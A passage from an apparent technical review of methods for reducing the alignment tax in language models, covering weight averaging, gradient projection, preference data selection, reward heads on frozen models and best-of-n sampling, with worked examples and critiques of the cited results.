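Suppose 20% of a model's biographies mention a woman and the developer wants 50%. The odds have to rise fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1, so exp(λ) = 4 and λ = 1.39. The target's divergence from the reference is only 0.22 nats, and the relative probabilities of different texts stay the same among biographies that mention a woman and among those that don't. If training rewarded every mention of a woman without a KL penalty, the share would go to 100%. Adding the penalty could in theory produce the same 50%, with a reward of 1 for a mention and β = 1/1.39 = 0.72, but the developer would have to find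 that value by trial.

Korbak and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million weights. In one task, every text had to contain the word "amazing", which appears in about one in 10,000 of the original model's texts. Across six such tasks, reinforcement learning without a penalty met the requirement quickly, but the model moved far from the original and its texts became much more alike. A KL penalty reduced this movement, but the texts still lost variety and training was unstable. With an explicit target, the model stayed much closer to the original and its texts remained varied.

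The method is slow when the feature is rare. Even an improved version needed a million samples before half of the texts contained "amazing". It is also hard to apply to helpfulness, because it suits properties that a program can check and count. The paper's title includes "no Catastrophic Forgetting", but the experiments measured distance from the original model and variety, not whether the model kept its old abilities.

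### Self-distillation from a demonstration

Often a developer has good example responses but no reward. SFT on those examples can pull the model a long way, because someone else wrote them. In Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, the same model plays two roles. The teacher sees the prompt x and a demonstration c, with an instruction to answer in its own way, and the student sees only the prompt. The student writes a response, and training reduces

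KL( student(· | x) ‖ teacher(· | x, c) ).

This data is on-policy, unlike the fixed text in Kaplan and colleagues' version of self-distillation. Shenfeld and colleagues show that a training step is equivalent to a reinforcement learning step with the reward log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x). If a response has a probability of 0.02 without the demonstration c and 0.10 with it, the reward is log 5, or 1.61. Because the reward comes from the demonstration, no one has to build a reward model.

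They checked the idea on a Qwen2.5 assistant with 7 billion weights, which had to choose the right call to a software tool. Alone, the model solved 42% of the problems. With a demonstration for each problem, it solved all of them. That is less impressive than it sounds, since the demonstration contains a correct answer, but the researchers read 50 of the responses and found valid reasoning in each. The more useful figure is the distance from the original model, which was 0.68 nats for the teacher and 1.26 for a model trained by SFT on the same demonstrations. (The first figure describes the teacher, so it shows that the student is aiming at something nearby, and the trained student could still end up further away.)

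When trained on three skills in sequence, the self-distilled model learned each new skill and kept the earlier ones, while the SFT model lost each skill once it began the next. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the target moves with the model. This fits the earlier finding that on-policy data protects old abilities under that condition. In theory, the reverse KL shown above should work better, but forward KL gave the best results in the experiments, so the derivation doesn't fully explain the method's success.

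The method relies on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt, which weak models may lack. The experiments teach skills and facts, so the damage from using the method for alignment is unknown. A demonstration of a safe or honest response could in principle work just as well, but a model that doesn't follow it would be a poor teacher.

### Averaging the weights

All the methods so far need text on which to compare outputs. Averaging needs none. After RLHF, a developer takes each weight and computes

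merged = (1 − α) × (weight before RLHF) + α × (weight after RLHF).

Suppose a model has three weights, which are (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) before RLHF and (2.4, −0.2, 0.5) after it. With α = 0.5, the merged weights are (2.2, −0.6, 0.5). Suppose also that the damage to old abilities is proportional to the squared distance from the original weights, and the shortfall in reward is proportional to the squared distance from the RLHF weights. The squared distance between the original and RLHF models is 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.80, and the squared distance from the merged model to each of them is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20. The merged model therefore has a quarter of the RLHF model's damage but keeps three quarters of its gain in reward.

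In general, this toy model has α² of the damage and 1 − (1 − α)² of the gain. At α = 0.2 these are 4% and 36%, and at α = 0.8 they are 64% and 96%. Real models don't follow these formulas exactly, but the first steps back from the RLHF weights can lose little reward if the reward has levelled off there.

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind FLAME, tested averaging against many other methods. They first applied SFT to OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with 3 billion weights. For RLHF, they repeatedly sampled 32 responses to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on it. As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and translation kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

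They then tried early stopping, penalties on changes in the weights, a penalty on changes in the outputs, LoRA (explained below) and averaging. Every method reduced the loss of old abilities but also lowered the reward. For a given reward, averaging kept more of the old abilities than nearly all the other methods. In a separate comparison using PPO, it also gave a better trade-off than KL penalties of 0.05 to 0.2.

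Mixing in pretraining text beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation, even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF text. Lin and colleagues suggest that the sample, a tiny fraction of 1.2 trillion tokens, contained too little text relevant to some abilities. That seems plausible, and averaging has the advantage that nobody has to guess which abilities need protecting.

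The toy calculation doesn't explain why averaging beats early stopping, because a run that stopped halfway along the same straight line would do as well. Lin and colleagues offer a theory based on features, the patterns a model uses to reach its answers. Models from before and after RLHF may rely on partly different features, and a merged model can use both sets. This should help most in the early layers, where different tasks have more in common. Averaging only the first eight or so of the 26 layers did raise both the reward and the old scores.

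They therefore chose a separate α for each third of the model. On Zephyr-7B-β, which is based on Mistral-7B and trained with DPO, this version raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%, reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. These gains are small, but none of the measured scores fell.

Their advice needs checking before use. They recommend α = 0.2 and report that it does not reduce alignment. But by their formula, the resulting model would be 80% the pre-RLHF model, so it is hard to see how it would lose no reward. They may have meant 20% of the old weights.

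### Averaging to restore calibration

Lin and colleagues average with the SFT model, so they can't recover anything that SFT destroyed. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) instead merges released assistants with their base models, and focuses mainly on calibration. On MMLU-Pro, the assistant version of Gemma 3 12B was only 2.6 points less accurate than its base model, but its calibration error was 0.53, up from 0.02. For Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy fell by half a point and the error rose from 0.06 to 0.45. On GPQA, the Gemma assistants' average confidence was over 90%, compared with around 40% for the base models.

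Merging reversed much of this. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and on GPQA. The merged model has 90% of the assistant's weights for BBH and 70% for GPQA.

| Test | Base accuracy (%) | Assistant accuracy (%) | Merged accuracy (%) | Assistant calibration error | Merged calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 46.5 | 50.7 | 51.0 | 0.198 | 0.074 |
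| GPQA | 31.5 | 29.1 | 33.0 | 0.320 | 0.065 |

The improvement in calibration is too large to be noise. It is less certain that merged models are also more accurate than both of their parents. Hu and colleagues report the best of several mixing ratios, and this choice alone could produce gains as small as the 0.3 and 1.5 points they found. The evidence is better for the larger Gemma models, whose accuracy on MMLU-Pro peaked more than 4 points above the assistant's. These models did best on knowledge tests at a ratio of around 0.4 to 0.5.

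Merging loses some of what the assistant learned after pretraining. As the base model's share grows, the merged model follows instructions less well and produces more toxic text. Hu and colleagues point out that no merged model was less safe than the public base model, but a company that was planning to release the assistant would still be releasing a less safe model if it chose a merged one instead. If a developer only wants confidence figures that match the model's accuracy, it is simpler to divide the assistant's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This can't improve accuracy, but it doesn't change the most probable answer or undo any of the safety training.

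### LoRA and gradient projection

Averaging undoes part of a change after training. Other methods restrict how the weights can change in the first place. The best known is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. For a weight matrix W, the model uses

W + B × A,

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the narrow side is 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. Developers use it mainly to save memory, but it seems natural to hope that a model with few trained weights will forget little.

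Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, restrict the direction of the change instead. They take a few hundred examples of abilities worth keeping and compute the gradient of the loss on them, meaning the direction in which the weights would have to move for that loss to rise fastest. A small step at right angles to this direction leaves the loss almost unchanged. So from each safety gradient g they subtract the part that lies along the protected directions u₁, u₂ and so on:

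g − (g · u₁) u₁ − (g · u₂) u₂ − …

The protected directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. For example, if a model has two weights, the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0), removing the gradient's component along that direction leaves (0, 4), so training changes only the second weight.

Sun and colleagues compared this projection with other methods on the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained on 10,000 safety examples with SFT and then DPO. WildChat and StrongReject measure safety, and AdvGLUE measures whether small changes to a text mislead the model. Higher scores are better on every test.

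| Method | WildChat | StrongReject | IFEval | MMLU | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 15.8 | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 46.3 |
| No protection | 59.4 | 99.9 | 43.3 | 69.0 | 34.5 |
| Averaging | 36.0 | 83.3 | 62.1 | 70.2 | 43.7 |
| LoRA | 80.8 | 99.9 | 16.8 | 61.2 | 26.3 |
| Mixing in general preference data | 17.6 | 75.7 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 44.7 |
| Gradient projection | 45.8 | 94.5 | 57.7 | 70.0 | 43.7 |

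Projection recovered 14 of the 24 points that unprotected training lost on IFEval, but lost 14 of the 44 points gained on WildChat. Averaging recovered more on IFEval but lost more safety. Mixing in general data removed almost all of the gain on WildChat. The best choice among these methods depends on how much a developer values each score.

LoRA did worst on old abilities. Its IFEval score fell to 16.8, far below that of ordinary training, and a Qwen model showed the same pattern. On GPQA, the Llama model scored 10%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the model must often have failed to choose an option, which looks more like changed behaviour than lost knowledge. With DPO alone, LoRA kept IFEval at 59.0, compared with 41.2 for ordinary training, but a developer can't rely on it to prevent forgetting.

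Sun and colleagues report an average gain across ten tests of 19.7% without protection and 33.0% with projection. This comparison is misleading because it averages relative changes, which gives heavy weight to SimpleQA, a test of factual recall with a starting score of only 1.9%. That score fell to 0.28% without protection and rose to 3.28% with projection, a difference that accounts for more than the whole improvement in the average. Without SimpleQA, the average gain would be 31.4% for unprotected training and 28.6% for projection.

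Projection also protects only what its examples represent. In a test with DPO on a Qwen model, the SimpleQA score fell from 3.3% to 1.6% without protection. It was 1.9% with examples of helpful answers alone and 3.2% with examples about truthfulness. The directions become outdated as the weights change, so Sun and colleagues recompute them every few steps. SFT took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for plain SFT and just over 4 hours with general data mixed in.

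### Moving the weights and moving the outputs

The LoRA result is less surprising if we distinguish changes in a model's weights from changes in its outputs. Suppose a model computes the score of an answer as a × b × x, where a and b are weights and x is the input. At first a = b = 1, so the score is 10 for an input of 10.

| Change | Distance moved by the weights | New score |
|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 0.5 | 1.12 | 10 |
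| a = 1.1, b = 1.1 | 0.14 | 12.1 |

The first change moves the weights eight times as far as the second but doesn't affect any output. The second raises the score by 2.1, which multiplies the odds of that answer by about 8. A limit of 0.2 on how far the weights move would rule out the harmless change but allow the harmful one. LoRA doesn't impose such a limit. It restricts the form of the change, but training can make the numbers in B and A any size.

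The same example shows a risk of averaging. Weights of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give identical outputs, but their average, (0, 0), gives every answer a score of zero. Averaging works in practice, probably because both models come from the same starting point and haven't moved far enough apart for this to happen.

Limits on outputs directly constrain the model's answers, which are what matter, but only for the prompts on which training measures them. In the example, the score for an input of x = 0 stays at zero whatever happens to a and b, so a penalty measured only there would miss every change. Limits on weights are crude, but they affect the answers to all prompts.

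This would explain two results that otherwise seem to conflict. Kaplan and colleagues found that a penalty on outputs protected known facts far better than penalties on weights, but their test questions closely resembled the training questions on which the penalty applied. Lin and colleagues found that averaging weights beat penalties on outputs when they tested translation and reading, tasks that had little in common with the RLHF prompts. Pretraining text similarly helped InstructGPT by extending the control of outputs to a much wider range of text.

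### Selecting the preference data

The remaining option is to keep the algorithm the same and train on less harmful data. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) give each preference pair three risk scores before running DPO. The first depends on the margin, the reference model's average log-probability per token for the preferred response minus its average for the rejected one. Margins far from zero in either direction count as risky. The second score is the difference in length between the two responses, and the third is the vocabulary overlap between the pair and a sample of general data, such as mathematics and programming problems.

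To test the scores, Kim and colleagues sorted the pairs into fifths by each score and trained a separate Llama 3.1 8B model on each fifth. Training on the fifth with the riskiest margins lowered the average on five general benchmarks by 3.5 points, while training on the safest fifth lowered it by 0.1. When they sorted by length, the riskiest fifth lowered the average by 2.2 points and the safest by 0.4. Overlap in vocabulary had no clear effect on forgetting, but the model learned less about preferences from the pairs with the most overlap.

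A pair can do harm even when the model already favours the preferred response, because DPO counts only changes from the reference model. At the start of training, it therefore gives a pair that the model already ranks correctly the same weight as one it ranks wrongly, and keeps pushing the probabilities of the two responses further apart.

The full method adds the three scores and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest totals. The table shows results for Llama on harmlessness preferences. The last column is the rise in the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability.

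| Training data | Loss on general benchmarks (points) | Gain on preferences (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| Random 5% | 1.1 | 7.0 |
| Selected 5% | 0.9 | 10.8 |

Nearly all the reduction in forgetting comes from training on less data, since training on a random 5% reduces it almost as much as training on the selected pairs. Selection matters more for learning the preferences, which the model learns better from the selected pairs than from the whole dataset. Selecting pairs is the only method here that reduced forgetting with no apparent loss of alignment. It also takes little compute, because scoring needs at most one pass of each pair through the reference model.

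The measure of alignment is weak, though. Even the best model in the table gives the preferred response a higher probability in only 56% of pairs, up from 45% before training. The figure also reflects how a model ranks existing responses, which can improve without the model writing better ones.

The table below compares all the methods. "Price" means the cost in alignment.

| Method | What it holds still | Result | Price |
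|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger KL penalty | Outputs on training prompts | SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered | Large loss of reward |
| Explicit target distribution | Outputs, apart from chosen properties | Less drift and more variety; old abilities untested | Hard to apply to goals such as helpfulness |
| On-policy self-distillation | Outputs, through a nearby teacher | New skills with much less forgetting than SFT | Untested on human preferences |
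| Averaging | Weights | Best trade-off in most comparisons by Lin and colleagues; better calibration | Some reward, instruction following or safety |
| LoRA | Most of the weights | Unreliable, sometimes worse than ordinary training | Little or none in safety scores |
| Gradient projection | Weights, in protected directions | Recovered over half of the IFEval loss | Some safety |
| Pretraining text in RLHF | Data, by keeping some of the old | Recovered most few-shot losses | Little reward, but less truthful answers |
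| Preference data selection | Data, by removing risky pairs | Loss cut from 5.4 to 0.9 points | None measured |

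## How can a model learn preferences without changing its output distribution?

The methods in the previous section let training change the model's outputs and then try to limit the side effects. The alternative is to train a model to recognise preferred answers without changing its output distribution. The model writes several responses as it would have before this training, a small added part scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. In principle, such training can't cause forgetting or new falsehoods, because it doesn't change how the model writes.

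In *Would I Lie To You?*, Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024) propose one such method, Direct Preference Heads (DPH). It adds a reward head, a small layer that scores a response from the model's internal state instead of producing text. They want to avoid two kinds of harm from RLHF. One is hallucination, for which they cite InstructGPT's closed-domain results, although RLHF did worse there only compared with SFT. The other is damage to reasoning, especially in small models. Bai and colleagues had found that RLHF lowered the scores of their small models, and Bekbayev and colleagues (2023) linked alignment during SFT to worse results on reasoning tests. Small models also suit the method because sampling several responses from them takes little compute.

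### From hidden state to reward

At each token, the last layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called the hidden state, and a component called the language modelling head turns this list into scores for the possible next tokens. DPH puts a second head beside the first. It reads the hidden state at the marker that ends the response, by which point the state can reflect the whole prompt and response. The reward is

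r = f(h) · v,

where h is the hidden state, f is a "pooling function" that transforms it, and v is a learned list of numbers as long as f(h). The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For example, if f(h) is (0.5, −1.0, 0.8) and v is (2.0, −0.5, 1.0), the reward is 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.3.

Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović tried three pooling functions. The simplest leaves h unchanged, so the head has only 1,536 weights. The others are a single layer with 2.4 million weights and a larger block with 19 million. The researchers chose the largest, but with the loss they used for their main results, it beat the simplest by at most about a point on three groups of benchmarks. These runs also trained the rest of the model, so much of the improvement may have come from that training.

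### Two losses

The head learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. Let r₊ be the reward of the preferred response and r₋ the reward of the rejected one. The "separable" loss treats each response on its own:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(r₊) − ε log σ(−r₊) − ε log σ(r₋) − (1 − ε) log σ(−r₋).

Here σ(r) works like the probability that a response is a good one. The number ε, called label smoothing, makes training aim for a probability of 1 − ε for the preferred response and ε for the rejected one, instead of 1 and 0. The slope of the loss with respect to r₊ is σ(r₊) − (1 − ε), which is zero when

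r₊ = log( (1 − ε) / ε ).

At ε = 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, the preferred reward settles at log 9 (about 2.2) and the rejected reward at about −2.2. Without smoothing, the rewards would never settle, because the loss would keep falling as they moved further apart.

The "contrastive" loss depends only on the difference between the rewards:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(r₊ − r₋) − ε log σ(r₋ − r₊).

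At ε = 0.1, the difference between the two rewards settles at 2.2, half the gap that the separable loss produces. The loss depends only on this difference, so rewards of 2.2 and 0 give the same loss as rewards of 12.2 and 10. With ε = 0, the loss is exactly the Bradley–Terry loss of an ordinary reward model.

These values apply to a response that wins or loses every comparison. If raters prefer a response in three quarters of its comparisons, the separable loss is minimised at a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, or a reward of about 0.85. The proofs also assume that training can set each reward freely. A real head computes all rewards with the same weights, so it may never reach these values. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović argue that smoothing makes the method robust to mislabelled pairs, but they did not test this on deliberately mislabelled data.

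In a shorter trial, the separable loss did better on language understanding and reading comprehension. The contrastive loss was 2 to 3 points better on three tests in which the model picks a continuation or a solution. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović suspect that several options in those tests are plausible, although only one counts as correct. The separable loss would then push a plausible but incorrect option towards −2.2, while the contrastive loss only requires it to score below the correct one. They used the separable loss for their main results.

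### The main model's outputs did change

The main experiments used a model with 551 million weights, which Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović had pretrained themselves. After SFT, they trained the reward head and the rest of the model together, adding the separable loss to the loss of conservative DPO. This variant of DPO assumes that a share ε of the preference labels are wrong:

loss = (1 − ε) × (DPO loss) + ε × (DPO loss with the two responses swapped).

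They set this ε to 0.25 and β to 0.6. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when β times the shift in log-odds equals log 3, so the log-odds should shift by 1.83. This shift makes the preferred response about six times as probable, relative to the rejected one, as it was before. A penalty on the distance from the original weights may have kept the model from shifting this far, but the training was still meant to change the output distribution.

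They had sensible reasons for this. The hidden states of a model trained only to produce text are unlikely to be ideal for scoring, and a model that writes better responses needs fewer samples to produce a good one. But this choice means their description of DPH as learning preferences "without directly affecting the output distribution" applies to the head and not to the model they trained. Even without DPO, the reward loss would have changed the hidden states that the language modelling head uses.

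### Results for the main model

GLUE is a collection of nine language understanding tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. The commonsense suite has seven tests, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande. RACE consists of multiple-choice questions about passages. The table gives average scores (%).

| Training and scoring method | GLUE | Commonsense | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, options ranked by probability | 68.2 | 53.0 | 53.8 |
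| Joint training, ranked by probability ("DPO") | 72.7 | 57.1 | 61.6 |
| Joint training, ranked by the reward head ("DPH") | 75.0 | 60.2 | 62.5 |

The "DPO" and "DPH" rows describe one model scored in two ways. They show that the head ranked the options better than the same model's probabilities did. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović report no model trained with DPO alone, so the rows don't establish their claim that DPH beats DPO alone.

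More than half of the improvement over SFT came from the change in the probabilities: 4.5 of 6.8 points on GLUE, 4.0 of 7.2 on the commonsense suite and 7.8 of 8.7 on RACE. Preference training therefore improved a small model's output distribution on these tests, whereas DPH is meant to avoid harming it. The training data probably helped a lot, because many of the pairs came from the training sets of the same benchmarks, with the correct option as the preferred response and a random wrong option as the rejected one.

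The head's own contribution was uneven. About two thirds of its gain on the commonsense suite came from HellaSwag, where accuracy rose from 44.8% to 59.4%. Average accuracy on the suite's other tests rose only from 59.1% to 60.4%. On PIQA, which asks for the better solution to an everyday physical problem, accuracy fell from 72.4% to 68.8%, slightly below the SFT model's. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović report no error bars because repeating the training would have cost too much, so the 0.9-point gain on RACE is weak evidence of an improvement.

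None of these benchmarks measures hallucination in free text. Each supplies a fixed set of possible answers and checks which one scores highest, so the model cannot invent one. DPH is meant to have the head choose among several responses written by the model, but these tests did not include that step. In the slides for a talk, Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović describe GLUE and RACE as tests for degradation caused by alignment, which is a reasonable use of them. They also used some training pairs from SQuADv2 to teach the head to score "unanswerable" above a random phrase when a passage lacked the answer. That skill is closer to avoiding hallucination, but they give no results for it.

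### Freezing the model

Only one of their experiments left the output distribution unchanged. They froze all the original weights of four Qwen1.5 models from Alibaba and trained only the pooling function and reward head. Each table cell shows two scores (%), the first when the model's probabilities rank the options and the second when the reward head ranks them.

| Frozen model | GLUE | Commonsense | RACE |
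|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights, base | 41.9 → 45.7 | 53.1 → 48.5 | 51.4 → 41.2 |
| 0.5 billion weights, chat | 39.8 → 49.0 | 49.7 → 49.7 | 50.3 → 46.9 |
| 1.8 billion weights, base | 47.0 → 59.2 | 62.5 → 51.6 | 68.1 → 46.6 |
| 1.8 billion weights, chat | 53.9 → 62.4 | 61.7 → 54.5 | 67.5 → 53.3 |

Letting the head choose the answers improved results on GLUE for all four models, but worsened them on RACE for all four and on the commonsense suite for three. With the larger base model, the RACE score fell by more than 21 points.

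Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović conclude that the frozen hidden states lack the features needed for long passages. That seems too strong. The larger base model gets 68% of the RACE questions right when its own probabilities are used to choose the answers, so it must be processing the passages fairly well. The information may just be hard to extract from the last layer at the final token. They also note that the head learns more slowly when the model is frozen, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

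The scores by probability also show how Alibaba's own alignment training affected the models. From base to chat, the smaller model lost 2.1 points on GLUE, 3.4 on the commonsense suite and 1.1 on RACE. The larger one gained 6.8 on GLUE and lost less than a point on each of the others. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović see this as further confirmation that alignment can harm reasoning in small models. The result agrees with what Bai and colleagues found, but it adds only a little evidence because it covers two sizes of one model family, the losses are modest, and the comparison can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training.

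In all six comparisons, the head scored higher on the chat model than on the base model of the same size. This is probably because, as Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović also suggest, the chat models had learned the message format, so the marker at the end of a response carried a better summary of that response. If so, a reward head on a frozen model may work best when earlier fine-tuning has already changed the model's output distribution.

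### How this differs from a separate reward model

An ordinary reward model has almost the same head. In the standard design described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a developer replaces a pretrained language model's language modelling head with a layer that turns the last token's hidden state into a single number. The resulting model can score text but can no longer generate it. The developer therefore has two separate models, and can train every weight of the reward model without affecting the one that generates text.

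DPH keeps both heads on one model. This saves memory because the scoring head adds 19 million weights, while a separate reward model as large as the language model would add 551 million. It also saves computation because generating a response already produces nearly everything the head needs to score it.

Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović list two more differences: DPH can learn from existing preference data, and developers don't use its scores for reinforcement learning. But a developer can also train an ordinary reward model on existing data and use it only to choose among finished responses, which would leave the output distribution unchanged too. Developers protect the distribution by not training the writing model on the scores. Using one model for both writing and scoring makes the distribution harder to protect, because the developer must either train the shared weights, which changes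 the outputs, or freeze them and accept a weaker head.

In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained reward models from a Gemma assistant with 2 billion weights. They measured the percentage of held-out pairs in which each reward model scored the preferred response higher.

| Reward model | 40,000 training pairs | 400,000 training pairs |
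|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, only the head trained | 63.9 | 63.8 |
| Model and head trained | 68.8 | 72.1 |
| Model and head trained, language modelling head kept | 71.5 | 73.2 |

The head on the frozen model did not improve with ten times as much data, so a shortage of examples wasn't what limited it. *OR Else* (2026) reports an even weaker result with a frozen one-billion-parameter Llama model. Its head reached only 60–61% accuracy on its training pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

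The method in the last row of the table is the closest to DPH's joint training. While the reward head learns, the language modelling head learns to predict the preferred responses, which keeps the hidden states useful for writing text. This made the reward model more accurate, particularly on unfamiliar data. With the larger training set, accuracy on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness rose from 73.4% to 79.8%. However, Yang and colleagues were trying to improve the reward model, and their method changes what the language modelling head would write.

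### Reading other layers and tokens

Later heads on frozen models have done much better, and most of them use more than the last layer's hidden state at the last token. The probe that Gekhman and colleagues used to find hidden knowledge had already suggested that a frozen model's hidden states can support better rankings than its probabilities do.

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained scoring heads on frozen Qwen3-VL vision-language models, with 2 to 32 billion weights, without using human preference labels. Each head learned to score a real caption above an altered one, such as one that changed a red fence to blue. The head averages the hidden states over all tokens of a response and takes the dot product of that average with a learned vector, so it has only 2,048 weights on the smallest model.

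The best layer to read always came before the last. It was four layers below the top in the smallest model and twelve below in the two largest. In the model with 4 billion weights, reading the best layer instead of the last raised the score by 5.8 points. The head on the largest model chose the preferred response in 72.4% of the pairs in VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of human judgements, compared with a published 65.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But on another benchmark, the frozen model scored higher when it gave its judgement in words (64.6%) than when it was read through the head (59.9%).

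Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, read every layer at every token. For each token, their head computes a reward r and a weight g between 0 and 1, and the score of the whole response is

R = Σ (g × r) / Σ g.

If one token has a reward of 2 and a weight of 0.9, and another has a reward of −1 and a weight of 0.1, the score is (1.8 − 0.1) / 1.0 = 1.7. The weights let the head base the score mostly on the tokens that best indicate whether the response is right.

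They trained the head on correct and incorrect solutions written by the frozen model. On competition mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B got 47.2% right with a single attempt. Using the head to choose among 64 attempts raised this to 62.6%. The head has only about 270,000 weights, yet the best of seven separate reward models, each with roughly 7 to 13 billion weights, reached 53.4%. One of the seven had trained on the same solutions and reached 50.2%, so familiarity with the problems doesn't explain the head's lead. On easier arithmetic word problems, the head averaged 89.0%, only slightly ahead of that model's 88.4%.

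These results suggest that freezing itself did not cause the poor RACE scores. They aren't a direct test, though, because the heads learned to recognise correct solutions or accurate captions, which are narrower targets than human preferences. A frozen model may represent them more clearly. *IntelliAsk* (2026) does train heads on human preferences, using a frozen model and a separate head for each of several qualities of a research question. It reads the last 50 tokens, and small transformer heads outperformed simpler ones.

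### Detecting falsehoods in free text

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) provides some of the evidence on free text that the DPH experiments lack. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained a linear head on a frozen 70-billion-parameter Llama model to estimate the probability that each token belongs to an invented name, date or citation. Given one invented item and one real one, the head scored the invented item higher about 87% of the time. The figure was 71% for a method based on how much the meaning of the model's answers varies between samples.

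Training the model with LoRA instead of freezing it raised the figure by only 3 points, from 87% to 90%. LoRA also changes how the model writes, so Obeso and colleagues added a penalty to limit the change. The labels are imperfect, since another language model with web search produced them and a human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50. Heads trained on long responses worked well on short answers, but heads trained on short answers worked less well on long responses. This is another reason not to assume that a head that ranks multiple-choice options well can recognise falsehoods in an essay.

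A head that detects a falsehood doesn't stop the model from writing it. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović name this as the main limitation of DPH. DPH can only detect harmful outputs, so the user or the company running the service has to reject them, and a cleverly written prompt might make the head give harmful text a high score. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes to find invented entities and to grade attempts to correct or retract them. These grades can serve as a reward, but training the model on them would change its output distribution.

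Li and colleagues tested whether a head can reduce hallucination only by choosing among responses. A frozen model wrote 16 captions for each picture, the head chose one, and the researchers measured how often the chosen caption mentioned an object that wasn't there. Heads trained on altered captions did no better than the model's single default caption. A head trained on the model's own successes and failures lowered the rate by 5.1 percentage points, and by 4.1 on a captioning task it had not trained on. The same kind of automatic check labelled the training data and measured the final rate, so the result covers invented objects, not accuracy in general.

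Only one of the three heads reduced hallucination and made the captions more accurate, and it scored lowest on VL-RewardBench, with 61.5% against 66.9% and 68.2% for the other two. A developer who chose a head by its benchmark score would have rejected it.

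## What do alignment methods that leave the model frozen gain and lose?

Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović designed their reward head to choose among several sampled responses. Other methods that leave the weights frozen adjust the probability of each next token or put worked examples in the prompt. None of these methods can make the model itself forget anything, because they don't change its weights. But users get their answers from the whole system, which is the model plus whatever selects, guides or prompts it. The system's answers follow a different distribution from the model's own, so the system can still lose abilities or state more falsehoods.

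### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. The scorer can be a reward head, a separate reward model or a program that checks answers. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability of each result. Let F be the probability that one sample scores no higher than response y, and G the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same score,

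P(system returns y) = Fⁿ − Gⁿ.

The first term is the chance that no sample beats y, and the second removes the cases in which every sample scores below it.

In the three-answer example, the model gives the confident false answer 30% of the time, and that answer receives the highest reward. With n = 4, the system returns it if it appears in at least one of the four samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76.

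| Answer | One sample | Best of 4 | RLHF optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and terse | 0.50 | 0.238 | 0.18 |
| Confident and false | 0.30 | 0.760 | 0.81 |
| "I don't know" | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

The flawed reward brings the hallucination back at nearly the rate RLHF produced, even though no weights have changed. The system answers "I don't know" even less often than the RLHF model did, because it returns that answer only if all four samples give it.

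There is a limit on how far best-of-n can move the answers. Rank all responses by score, and let u be the rank of a response as a fraction between 0 and 1. For a single sample, every value of u is equally likely. For the best of n samples, the density is n × uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log u is −1/n. The KL divergence from the model is the average of the log of this density:

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

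At n = 4 this is 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. It is accurate when each response is so improbable that samples rarely repeat. In the three-answer example, the true KL is 0.52 nats at n = 4. At n = 16 the true KL is 1.18 nats and the bound is 1.84.

Best-of-n also uses this divergence efficiently. In the example, an RLHF optimum with the same average reward as best-of-4 (0.76) would have a KL of 0.51 nats, almost the same as best-of-4's.

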